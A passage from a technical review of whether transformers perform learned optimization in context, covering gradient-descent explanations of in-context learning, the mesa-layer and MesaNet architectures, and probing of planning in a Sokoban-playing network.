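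The case therefore depends on the measurements. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt, then separately finetuned it on the same examples. To make the comparison fair, they finetuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, one at a time, in the same order as in the prompt.

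| Measurement | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the questions that finetuning corrected, share that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | None |
| Similarity between the two changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the question, prompted and finetuned | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

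The large overlap in corrected questions is unsurprising, because prompting got about 76% of all questions right on average and so would have got most of any group right. Questions that a little finetuning can fix are probably also among the easier ones.

The cosine similarities of about 0.2 are clearly above chance, but they still mean the two changes are about 78 degrees apart. According to the review, any two changes that improve a model's performance might resemble each other more than either resembles noise, whatever mechanism produced them.

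The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. If prompting worked like this finetuning, the last two figures should have been much closer.

Dai and colleagues also built an attention layer modeled on momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by carrying over part of earlier steps. The layer adds a running average of past values, weighted toward recent ones. It raised average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They counted this as further support for the theory, but noted that the layer strengthens attention to recent words, which other researchers had already found helpful in language models.

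### Better metrics and an untrained baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the metric for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to the same length before subtracting the original from it, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

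Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1. Prompting adds a random vector $r$, and finetuning adds a random vector $r'$. Both vectors have length √3 and are at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The new outputs both have length 2, so scaling them to length 1 halves them. Subtracting $z$ then leaves $(r - z)/2$ and $(r' - z)/2$. Both contain $-z/2$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. How much the flaw matters in practice depends on the size of the changes. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

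Dai and colleagues had compared the attention weights themselves, which are similar largely because both sets come from the same original model. Deutch and colleagues also fixed this metric, by comparing the changes in the weights instead.

They then ran the whole comparison on models that couldn't have learned anything. One had random parameters throughout. Another had random parameters except for its layer normalization and its embeddings, which convert words into activations and back. Averaging their results over the five datasets they reported gives:

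| Similarity between prompting and finetuning | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalization trained | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The similarity in attention outputs is therefore no evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. The result for attention weights is less clear, because the trained model scored higher on average, though not on every dataset. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which is accurate for the outputs but overstated for the weights.

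Their reason for using this baseline came from the 2019 paper. They argued that an untrained network can't have a *learned* optimizer, so no similarity found in it can count as evidence of mesa-optimization. This is one of the few places in the debate where the concept influenced the design of an experiment.

They also identified a reason, which they call *layer causality*, that prompting could never be quite the same as finetuning. In a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers before it. But in finetuning, the error travels backwards from the end of the network, so the update to each layer depends on the layers after it.

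Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this problem, in which each layer predicts the next word and is updated using only its own error. Similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes to attention weights. They cautioned that the scores were still low and that the improvement might have come from side effects, such as this version's larger updates.

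Finally, they noticed that people had been using "gradient descent" for two different things. In the synthetic experiments, the network fits a small model, such as a line, that exists only in its activations. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the transformer itself, which has billions of parameters and a far more complicated gradient. Evidence against implicit finetuning therefore doesn't count against the possibility that a language model fits some small internal model to its prompt.

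### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. It rests on a simple argument:

1. Suppose that giving a model examples in its prompt is equivalent to training it on them with some optimizer. The prompted model and the trained model must then give the same output for every question.
2. If so, reordering the examples must change both outputs by the same amount.
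3. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before taking a step, and an average doesn't depend on order. Reordering the examples changes nothing.
4. Reordering the examples in a prompt does change a language model's output. So the model isn't carrying out full-batch gradient descent.

The argument depends on the optimizer using all the examples at once. Take the rule $y = wx$ with a starting weight of 0, a step size of 0.5 and two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4). Adding up the two gradients gives the same weight in either order, but taking a step after each example doesn't:

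| Order of examples | Weight after one step on both together | Weight after a separate step on each |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (1, 4) | 3 | 2.5 |
| (1, 4), then (1, 2) | 3 | 2 |

Shen and colleagues' argument therefore does not rule out an optimizer that handles examples one at a time. Deutch and colleagues pointed out that Dai and colleagues had finetuned their models that way, so the test doesn't address the claim it was meant to challenge. The argument also doesn't rule out a transformer whose layers each take a gradient step but cannot attend to later parts of the prompt, because such a model corrects each example's error using only the examples before it.

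Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this by measuring how much the order of examples affected different optimizers. They prompted LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with eight news stories labeled by topic, and repeated this with the stories in ten different orders. They also trained it on the same stories using full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which takes a step after each small batch) and Adam (which adapts its step sizes). The model's output varied much more with the order of the stories in the prompt than with their order in training. They found the same pattern in two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

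This makes ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam less plausible as explanations of in-context learning, but it doesn't cover the finetuning that Dai and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes through the examples and found that order mattered less as training went on. They needed to test a single pass, where order should matter most.

### Parameters and outputs in real models

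Shen and colleagues also compared the parameters of real models with those in the 2022 construction. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the entries in its value matrix. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

Rewriting the construction in a different coordinate system fills its matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what an attention layer computes. Gradient descent on the prompt therefore doesn't need sparse matrices, and their absence rules out only the particular version of the construction that von Oswald and colleagues wrote down.

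A better objection concerns the step size, which the construction divides by the number of examples. A language model's parameters are fixed before anyone writes the prompt, so Shen and colleagues asked how they could contain the right number to divide by. They also checked GPT-J at several points late in training and found that its parameters kept changing while its ability to learn from a prompt stayed about the same. They concluded that any equivalence would have to hold for a whole family of parameter settings.

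In their broadest experiment, they took between one and eight examples from each of four datasets and either put them in LLaMA-7B's prompt or finetuned the model on them. Then they compared the ten most likely next words from each version. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders produced much more similar lists than a prompt and a finetuned model did. The same was true when they finetuned only the value matrix of a single layer, which was their guess at where a small internal model might be. They could not try every possible part of the network, so many possible internal models remain untested.

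One check in the paper weakens this result. Most pairs of finetuned models, taken from different learning rates and stages of training, also had little overlap. If two runs of gradient descent don't match by this measure, a mismatch between gradient descent and prompting is only weak evidence that they work differently.

The differences in accuracy are more informative. LLaMA-7B classified 42% of unseen news stories correctly after finetuning on eight stories, and 69% after finetuning on 512. The second figure is roughly what it achieved with a few examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggested that the prompted model recognizes the task from the examples and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. That could explain why prompting needs so few examples, since eight are hardly enough to learn a task from but probably enough to identify a familiar one.

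### Rival accounts

Other researchers had already proposed similar explanations. According to *Context Collapse*, Xie and colleagues' 2022 account treats learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference, in which the model infers which pretraining task best fits the examples. Olsson and colleagues emphasized induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. In 2023, two groups, one led by Todd and the other by Hendel, reported that models compress the examples into a single *function vector* or *task vector* that steers them toward the task.

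| Account | What the examples do | What it predicts that others need not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Provide errors for the network to reduce | Prompting changes the output in the way that training steps on the same examples would |
| Inference over latent tasks | Show which familiar task this is | Wrong answers in the examples do little harm if the task is still recognizable |
| Induction heads | Provide patterns to match and continue | Disabling particular attention heads removes most of the benefit |
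| Function or task vectors | Produce a vector that triggers the task | Inserting the vector makes the model do the task with no examples in the prompt |

Some evidence favours the view that models infer a latent task from the prompt. *Context Collapse* cites work by Min and colleagues, who found that the format of a prompt often matters more than whether its examples are correct. If a model were training on those examples, incorrect ones should teach it to give wrong answers.

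The order test, however, is as much a problem for this account as for gradient descent. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who treats the examples as independent would reach the same conclusion in any order, but real models are sensitive to order.

The accounts can also be true together. Inference over tasks describes what the model computes, while induction heads and task vectors are parts of the mechanism that might compute it. A task vector could be the result of something like a gradient step. Each account makes some predictions of its own, but confirming one account's predictions wouldn't necessarily refute the other accounts.

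### Implicit weight updates

Most of this debate took place between 2022 and 2024 and concerned models that are old and small by today's standards. Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved away from the question of whether prompting is the same as finetuning.

Dherin and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer block with context behaves exactly like one without context whose weights have changed. A block consists of an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context, $a + \Delta a$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The context then has the same effect as adding

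$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

to $W$, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \Delta a)$. With single numbers, if the weight is 2 and the context raises the attention output from 3 to 4.5, the result is 9 either way: 2 × 4.5, or a new weight of 3 times the old output of 3. The update is always of rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row and so can change the matrix only in a very limited way.

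The result improves on Dai and colleagues' formula because it doesn't require removing the softmax, but it has the same limitation as evidence. It holds for any parameters, trained or random, and for any context, helpful or not, so the update need not reduce an error. Dherin and colleagues claim only that the mechanism may help explain learning from a prompt. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory and suggested analysing the updates in models trained on language as a next step. That analysis would be more informative than the identity itself, because it could show whether the updates tend to reduce an error.

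### Learning more from surprising examples

A more direct test comes from psycholinguistics. After people hear "Ann gave the boy a book", they are more likely to use the same structure instead of the one in "Ann gave a book to the boy". Linguists call this *structural priming*. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) treats it as a simple form of in-context learning, with the earlier sentence as the example.

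In people, a structure has a stronger effect when it is rare or unexpected, which is called the *inverse frequency effect*. According to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), surprise should make no difference if hearing a structure merely leaves it active in memory for a while. If people instead adjust their expectations in response to errors, a surprising sentence should have a larger effect because it produces a larger error. For example, if someone expects a structure with 90% probability after a certain verb, hearing it produces an error of 0.1, while hearing the alternative produces an error of 0.9.

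In 2024, *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* reported that language models showed an inverse frequency effect, which depended on the structure each verb usually takes. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models learn in context from their prediction errors. According to *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026), Zhou and colleagues found the effect and concluded that in-context learning involves an implicit error-driven mechanism like gradient descent.

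This is probably the best recent evidence for some form of the hypothesis, because the prediction came from the theory and could have failed. But it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian might expect the usual structure with 90% probability and give that expectation as much weight as ten earlier sentences, nine with the usual structure and one with the alternative. Another usual sentence would raise the probability of the usual structure by less than one percentage point, from 9/10 to 10/11. An unusual sentence would raise the probability of the alternative by about eight points, from 1/10 to 2/11. Both changes are exactly one eleventh of the prediction error, so in this case Bayesian inference is error-driven learning with a particular step size.

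Researchers have begun to look for the mechanism inside the models. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* describes experiments that extract steering vectors (vectors that push a model toward a behaviour) from prompts with one or seven sentences, edit the vectors' information about a verb's usual structure, and measure how the model's choice of structure changes. Such interventions could show whether the size of an error determines the size of the update. The paper also notes that short-lived activation and error-driven learning could operate together.

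### Comparison with simple classifiers

Narnoli and Surdeanu asked which simple learning method language models behave like. They compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with two classifiers given the same examples. One was logistic regression, a linear method they chose to represent gradient descent. The other was *k*-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar examples and takes their most common label. They used six text classification datasets and one to thirty examples per question.

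The language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours. Agreement varied widely between datasets, as the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples show. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy of nearest neighbours | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
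| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The two methods in the last row have almost the same accuracy but give nearly unrelated answers, so matching accuracy is poor evidence of a shared algorithm. Some of the agreement on news stories comes from both methods usually being right. Kappa would be about 0.72 even if their mistakes were independent.

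Narnoli and Surdeanu found more agreement on datasets where the examples were more relevant to the question. They concluded that a language model relies on its examples when they are relevant and otherwise on what it learned in pretraining. This fits the results for SST-2, where the language model did much better than the classifiers given the same examples. However, the correlation is based on only six datasets, and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause.

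The preference for nearest neighbours is not strong evidence against gradient descent either. The researchers picked the examples most similar to each question, which suits nearest neighbours because it relies on similarity. They also note that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched the language models better.

### Learning from scores

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extended the idea from prompts containing questions with correct answers to prompts containing several of the model's own earlier attempts at one task, each with a score, and a request for a better attempt. The paper's theory compares learning from such a prompt with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each output more or less likely in proportion to its reward.

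They showed that linear attention can use the scores as its attention weights. If attempt $i$ has representation $y_i$ and score $r_i$, the network's internal state $h$ becomes

$$h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i.$$

This exactly matches a REINFORCE step only in a simplified model, and only if the average score is subtracted from each score. With scores of 60 and 80, subtracting the average gives −10 and 10, so the state moves away from the worse attempt and toward the better one. Without the subtraction, it moves toward both. Kaneko and Baldwin say they proved only that suitable parameters exist, and they looked for separate evidence that pretrained models do something similar.

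The researchers tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. On a reading comprehension task and a set of mathematics problems, the correlation between an attempt's score and the change in its probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. It disappeared when they shuffled the scores. They showed more directly that the models use the scores by erasing the models' internal representation of them one layer at a time. This weakened the correlation most in the later layers, where attention had also followed the scores most closely.

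It is less certain whether the models use the scores as REINFORCE would. Kaneko and Baldwin compared the effect of a prompt containing eight attempts with the effect of one REINFORCE step on the same attempts, and found cosine similarities above 0.45. But both procedures may make all eight attempts more likely, which alone would produce a positive similarity. A model might also favour high-scoring attempts without any special algorithm, if it has learned from ordinary text that high scores are good.

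The result bears on the complaint that the small regression transformers could not change their objective. Here the prompt supplies the measure of success, and a different scoring rule would lead the same model toward different outputs. When Kaneko and Baldwin repeated the process for ten rounds, feeding new attempts and scores back into the prompt, performance improved quickly and then levelled off. That loop generates candidates and evaluates them, so it looks much more like search than a single attention layer does. But the scores come from outside the network, so the network is only part of the optimizer.

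### What the hypothesis contributed

None of these studies has found an error function inside a pretrained language model and shown that it falls step by step as the model reads examples. Researchers had a specific objective and algorithm to look for in small transformers trained on sequences of numbers, but for language models they have similarities in behaviour, algebraic identities that hold for any network, and good evidence that surprising examples have larger effects. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with a single theory.

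The strong claim that prompting is a hidden form of finetuning has not held up well, but it was specific enough for people to find out what was wrong with it. Dai and colleagues said which parameters the examples should affect, in what order, and how to measure the result, so Deutch and colleagues could retest the claim as stated. Deutch and colleagues' point about layer causality applies to any future theory that compares a forward pass with training. Researchers have also become more careful to distinguish what a transformer *could* compute from what a pretrained one does, as Kaneko and Baldwin do explicitly.

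Most of the credit belongs to the gradient-descent hypothesis rather than to mesa-optimization. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues cite the 2019 paper, and the studies of priming grew out of theories about human language. The concept's clearest contribution is the untrained baseline, though a careful experimenter might have included one anyway.

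## Network layers designed from the idea

The hypothesis that transformers learn in context by gradient descent also suggested a way to build new networks. If a transformer needs many layers to fit a linear model to its prompt, engineers could give it a single layer that finds the best fit directly. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer, in their 2023 paper. Two years later, *MesaNet* put a faster version into language models with about a billion parameters.

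### The mesa-layer

At each position $t$ in a sequence, the mesa-layer finds the linear model $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

and applies that model to the query $q_t$. The keys $k_i$ are the inputs of the examples, the values $v_i$ are their targets, and the query is the new input. Ordinary attention uses the same three kinds of vector, but nothing in its design makes the values targets. The last term of the formula is a regularizer, which penalizes large weights so that the model doesn't fit a few examples too closely. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty, and the network learns a suitable $\lambda$ during training.

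The best model has an exact formula:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{\top}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the earlier example, with inputs 1 and 2, targets 2 and 4, and a query of 3, the first sum is 10 and the second is 5, so the layer returns 10/(5 + 1/λ) × 3. This is 5 for λ = 1 and approaches the exact answer, 6, as λ grows. One step of linear attention gave 3. If λ is very small, 1/λ is much larger than 5 and the layer returns roughly 10 × λ × 3, which is what linear attention computes with a step size of λ.

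Inverting a large matrix from scratch at every position would be slow. The original mesa-layer avoids this with recursive least squares, a method that von Oswald and colleagues trace to Gauss. It stores the inverse, $R_t$, which starts at $\lambda I$, and corrects it for each new key:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^{\top}R_{t-1}k_t}.$$

With λ = 1, the example goes as follows:

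| Examples seen | $R$ | Sum of value × key | Weight $\Phi$ | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 | 10 | 5/3 | 5 |

The layer only has to store $R$ and the running sum, however long the sequence is, whereas a standard transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier position.

### Adding the layer as a test

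Von Oswald and colleagues saw the mesa-layer as another way to test their hypothesis. They reasoned that if trained transformers approximate a least-squares fit over many layers, a single layer that computes the whole fit should improve performance.

On the synthetic sequences, a single mesa-layer did much better than a single layer of linear attention and slightly better than six. A two-layer network, with a softmax layer to pair neighbouring observations and a mesa-layer to fit a model to the pairs, outperformed seven-layer transformers on all three kinds of sequence: linear, partially observed and nonlinear. Networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than this hybrid, which fits the theory, because the regression can't start until the observations have been paired.

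This is fairly weak evidence about what ordinary transformers do, because a built-in least-squares layer could improve their performance whatever method they used before. Von Oswald and colleagues also noted that standard transformers approach the hybrid's performance as they get deeper. But least squares is the best possible method on the simplest task, so any good learning algorithm would approach the same limit. The probes and the mistake with false pairs are better evidence.

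The researchers then trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They kept softmax attention in the first layer and used softmax attention, linear attention or mesa-layers in the rest. The mesa-layers consistently beat linear attention. They roughly matched softmax attention in two-layer models and came close to it in four-layer models, although the hypothesis had led the researchers to expect an improvement over it. The researchers acknowledged that these results couldn't establish whether standard transformers perform mesa-optimization, but they thought the hybr id models' strong performance suggested that standard transformers might.

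### Scaling up to MesaNet

The original layer was hard to scale because each inverse depends on the previous one, so training has to go through the sequence one position at a time. Modern chips are fast because they process many positions at once. The recursion also works poorly with forget gates, which gradually reduce the influence of older text and which most modern recurrent language models use. Each forgetting step divides the stored inverse by a number below 1, so the inverse can grow without limit. At 400 million parameters, the original layer trained about ten times more slowly than the new version and had about 23% worse perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

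*MesaNet* stores the two sums in the formula instead of the inverse. Call the sum of values times keys $G$, and the sum of keys times keys $H$. The layer first solves

$$(H_t+\Lambda)\,q_t^{*}=q_t$$

for an adjusted query $q_t^*$, where $\Lambda$ is the regularizer, and then outputs $G_t q_t^*$. In the example with $\Lambda$ = 1, the adjusted query is 3/6 = 0.5 and the output is 10 × 0.5 = 5, as before. To solve the equation, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate answer over a number of steps. The expensive part of each step has the same form as linear attention, for which fast parallel code already existed.

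This is close to the algorithm von Oswald and colleagues had proposed for deep transformers, except that MesaNet rescales the input entirely inside one layer.

The researchers trained models with 140 million, 440 million and about a billion parameters, each on 15 billion and on 50 billion tokens of text. They compared MesaNet with a transformer and several recurrent models, using the same data and overall architecture and tuning the learning rate for each model separately. The largest MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 on six text collections, slightly better than the 13.87 of Gated DeltaNet, its closest existing recurrent competitor, and about equal to the transformer's. Other tests showed larger differences:

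| Billion-parameter models, 50 billion tokens | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that benefits from long context (% correct) | 44.3 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Recalling information from the prompt (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples (% correct) | 7.3 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |

The transformer's large lead in recall is unsurprising, since it can look up any earlier token while MesaNet must compress them all into two matrices per attention head. MesaNet predicted text better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later. MesaNet's advantage at unscrambling words is interesting because the task requires learning from examples, but all the scores are low, and the transformer did better at translation from examples.

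MesaNet's main disadvantage is the extra computation when it runs. With 30 solver steps, which the researchers used for most results, the layer needs about 30 times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), which proposes a competing recurrent layer, criticizes this extra computation. A stopping rule reduced the average to about nine steps without hurting performance. The slowdown is also smaller than the increase in arithmetic, because moving data in and out of memory often takes longer than the calculations.

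### Fast weights and test-time training

A network design that works at this scale is the kind of practical result one would hope for from a fruitful concept. But much of the design came from an older line of research on *fast weights*, temporary weights that a network rewrites as it reads its input. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed them in the early 1990s. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues pointed out that linear attention is a fast-weight system, because it builds a temporary weight matrix by adding up products of values and keys. They proposed DeltaNet, which corrects its errors instead of just adding:

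$$\Phi_t=\Phi_{t-1}+\beta\,(v_t-\Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

This is one step of gradient descent on the latest example, with step size $\beta$. *MesaNet* shows that, without forgetting, the mesa-layer follows the same rule with the matrix $R_t$ in place of $\beta$. This makes the update a form of Newton's method, which adjusts each step for the curvature of the error.

The difference is easiest to see if the two example pairs appear several times. With a step size of 0.1 for linear attention and DeltaNet, and λ = 1 for the mesa-layer, the predictions for an input of 3 are:

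| Times the two pairs have appeared | Linear attention | DeltaNet | Mesa-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Twice | 6 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Three times | 9 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

When an example is repeated, linear attention's output moves past the correct answer and continues to grow, because its updates don't depend on its errors. DeltaNet's output approaches the answer gradually, while the mesa-layer's is close after the example's first appearance.

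Similar layers came from test-time training, a method introduced in 2020 that updates a model's parameters while it is in use to help it adapt to unfamiliar data. Other researchers later turned the method into a layer that trains a small network on the keys and values in the prompt. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* describes test-time regression, a 2025 framework by Wang and colleagues that treats linear attention, DeltaNet and the mesa-layer as different ways of approximately solving one regression problem.

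Even the mesa-layer's exact formula had appeared four months earlier, in Garnelo and Czarnecki's *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention* (2023). They were looking for useful computations on keys, values and queries that attention can't efficiently approximate, and settled on regularized least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this "intention" layer is the same as theirs except that it isn't restricted to earlier positions. Garnelo and Czarnecki knew the 2022 paper on in-context gradient descent, but used it to interpret their layer as what attention would compute if it could take unlimited gradient steps.

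Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, started from the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and reached nearly the same objective as MesaNet. They calculated that MesaNet's regularization is too weak to keep it numerically stable in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, and reported that its public code repeatedly failed in their experiments. The MesaNet researchers had used higher precision inside the solver and warned that lower precision might cause trouble, so the calculation doesn't undermine their results. But Peng and colleagues' version seems more practical, and they have released models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that combine it with other layers.

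The layer could therefore have been invented without the mesa-optimization hypothesis, but the hypothesis gave von Oswald and colleagues a reason to build it and explained why a softmax layer should come first. MesaNet depends less on the hypothesis. It combines neighbouring positions with a short convolution, already a standard component of recurrent models, and the MesaNet paper describes the layer as perhaps most closely related to Schmidhuber's fast weights.

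The layer has since led to new methods for training ordinary networks. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, by some of the same researchers, starts from the fact that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to linear attention over its training examples. It replaces that attention with MesaNet's or DeltaNet's update, so a rule designed to run inside a network becomes the base optimizer. The resulting methods performed about as well as Muon, a recent optimizer.

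### When engineers supply the optimizer

Engineers built the optimizer into MesaNet, as they had built tree search into TreeQN, so MesaNet is also not an example of what worried Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer that arises without being designed. Its success shows that internal optimization can be useful in a language model. That makes it somewhat more plausible that training would favour such a process, but does not show that training would produce one that wasn't built in.

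Training still chooses what the layer optimizes, because it determines how the network turns text into keys and values, and so which regression problem each attention head solves. The MesaNet paper makes this connection to the 2019 paper, noting that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. This could make MesaNet a convenient place to study learned objectives, since researchers know exactly where to find them. The paper mainly analyses how difficult the regression problems are. In almost every layer, one or two heads had problems that became harder to solve as the text got longer, while the rest stayed easy. This analysis doesn't show what the heads are predicting or why it helps.

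Knowing a layer's formal objective may not be enough to understand it, either. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied two designs that train a small internal network to map keys to values. They retrained the models with the internal learning rule reversed, so that each step made the fit worse. Performance barely changed, and the language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

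Their explanation is that the rest of the network adapts. Suppose linear attention has given our example a weight of 1. Reversing the update would make the weight −1, but if the network learns to supply values of −2 and −4 instead of 2 and 4, the weight is 1 again. Liu and colleagues proved that a broad class of these layers is equivalent to a form of linear attention, and concluded that the layers mix information instead of memorizing it. An engineer who relied on the objective in the code would have misunderstood what the layer contributes.

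Solving the regression problem properly helps MesaNet, but only modestly. Its average perplexity was 13.79, against 14.03 for a separately trained model with gated linear attention, which is what MesaNet becomes with no solver steps. This comparison is fairer than giving MesaNet too few solver steps. That does make its predictions worse, but a mismatch with the number of steps used in training could explain the result. Liu and colleagues, who did not test the mesa-layer, gave that explanation when *extra* steps hurt their own models.

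## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is the best-studied candidate for an optimizer that arose in training, unlike MesaNet's, which engineers designed. Guez and colleagues gave the network no planning algorithm, but it behaved as if it had one. Other researchers have since examined the internals of networks with the same design. One team has at different times called its network a mesa-optimizer, reported with low confidence that it doesn't search, and found something much like a search in it.

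### The puzzle and the network

In the version researchers use, four boxes and four targets lie among walls in an 8-by-8 area. The player moves one square at a time and can push a box but not pull it. A box in a corner is stuck because the player can't get behind it, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing one box to the nearest target can also block the only route for another. The obvious first move may lose the level long before the mistake becomes visible, so looking ahead helps a lot.

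Guez and colleagues call their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The standard version has three layers with 32 *channels* each, and each channel holds one number for every square. A layer updates the numbers for each square using those for the square itself and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

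They trained the DRC by reinforcement learning and compared it with other networks, some of which had a planning procedure in their structure. After a billion training steps, the networks solved these shares of new levels:

| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | None | 96% |
| I2A | Simulation of future moves | 84% |
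| LSTM without the board layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 56% |

The DRC also performed well on harder puzzles than it had trained on. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

They then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This gave it more time to compute but no new information, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM without the board layout showed no such gain.

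Extra time should help a planner, but it might also help other systems. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the 2024 post announcing FAR.AI's replication of the network, called the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked what evidence showed that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to extract more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network would.

### Holding a plan and searching for one

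In their 2024 paper on the network, Taufeeque and colleagues noted that Guez and colleagues had never defined planning precisely. Taufeeque's group distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse.

They define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple probe can read the future actions from the network's activations, and if editing the activations so that the probe reads different actions changes what the network does.

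Their definition of *search* also requires the network to compare several plans and choose the best, though the plans can be incomplete and the evaluation rough.

A network could have a plan without having searched for it. It could write a route into its memory by following fixed rules, without comparing that route with another. To show that the network searches, researchers have to find the alternatives it rejected and what caused it to reject them.

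### Plans decoded square by square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe's only input was the network's memory for that one square, and each had just 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution by itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's memory. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input barely helped, so the network apparently stores its plan for each square in its memory for that square.

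The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes at a time grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes a longer route replaced one that ran into an obstacle, or two boxes exchanged targets. Bush and colleagues thought this closely resembled a parallel version of *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

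To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one for either the agent or a box. They edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box toward the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level using the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

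| What the edit redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |
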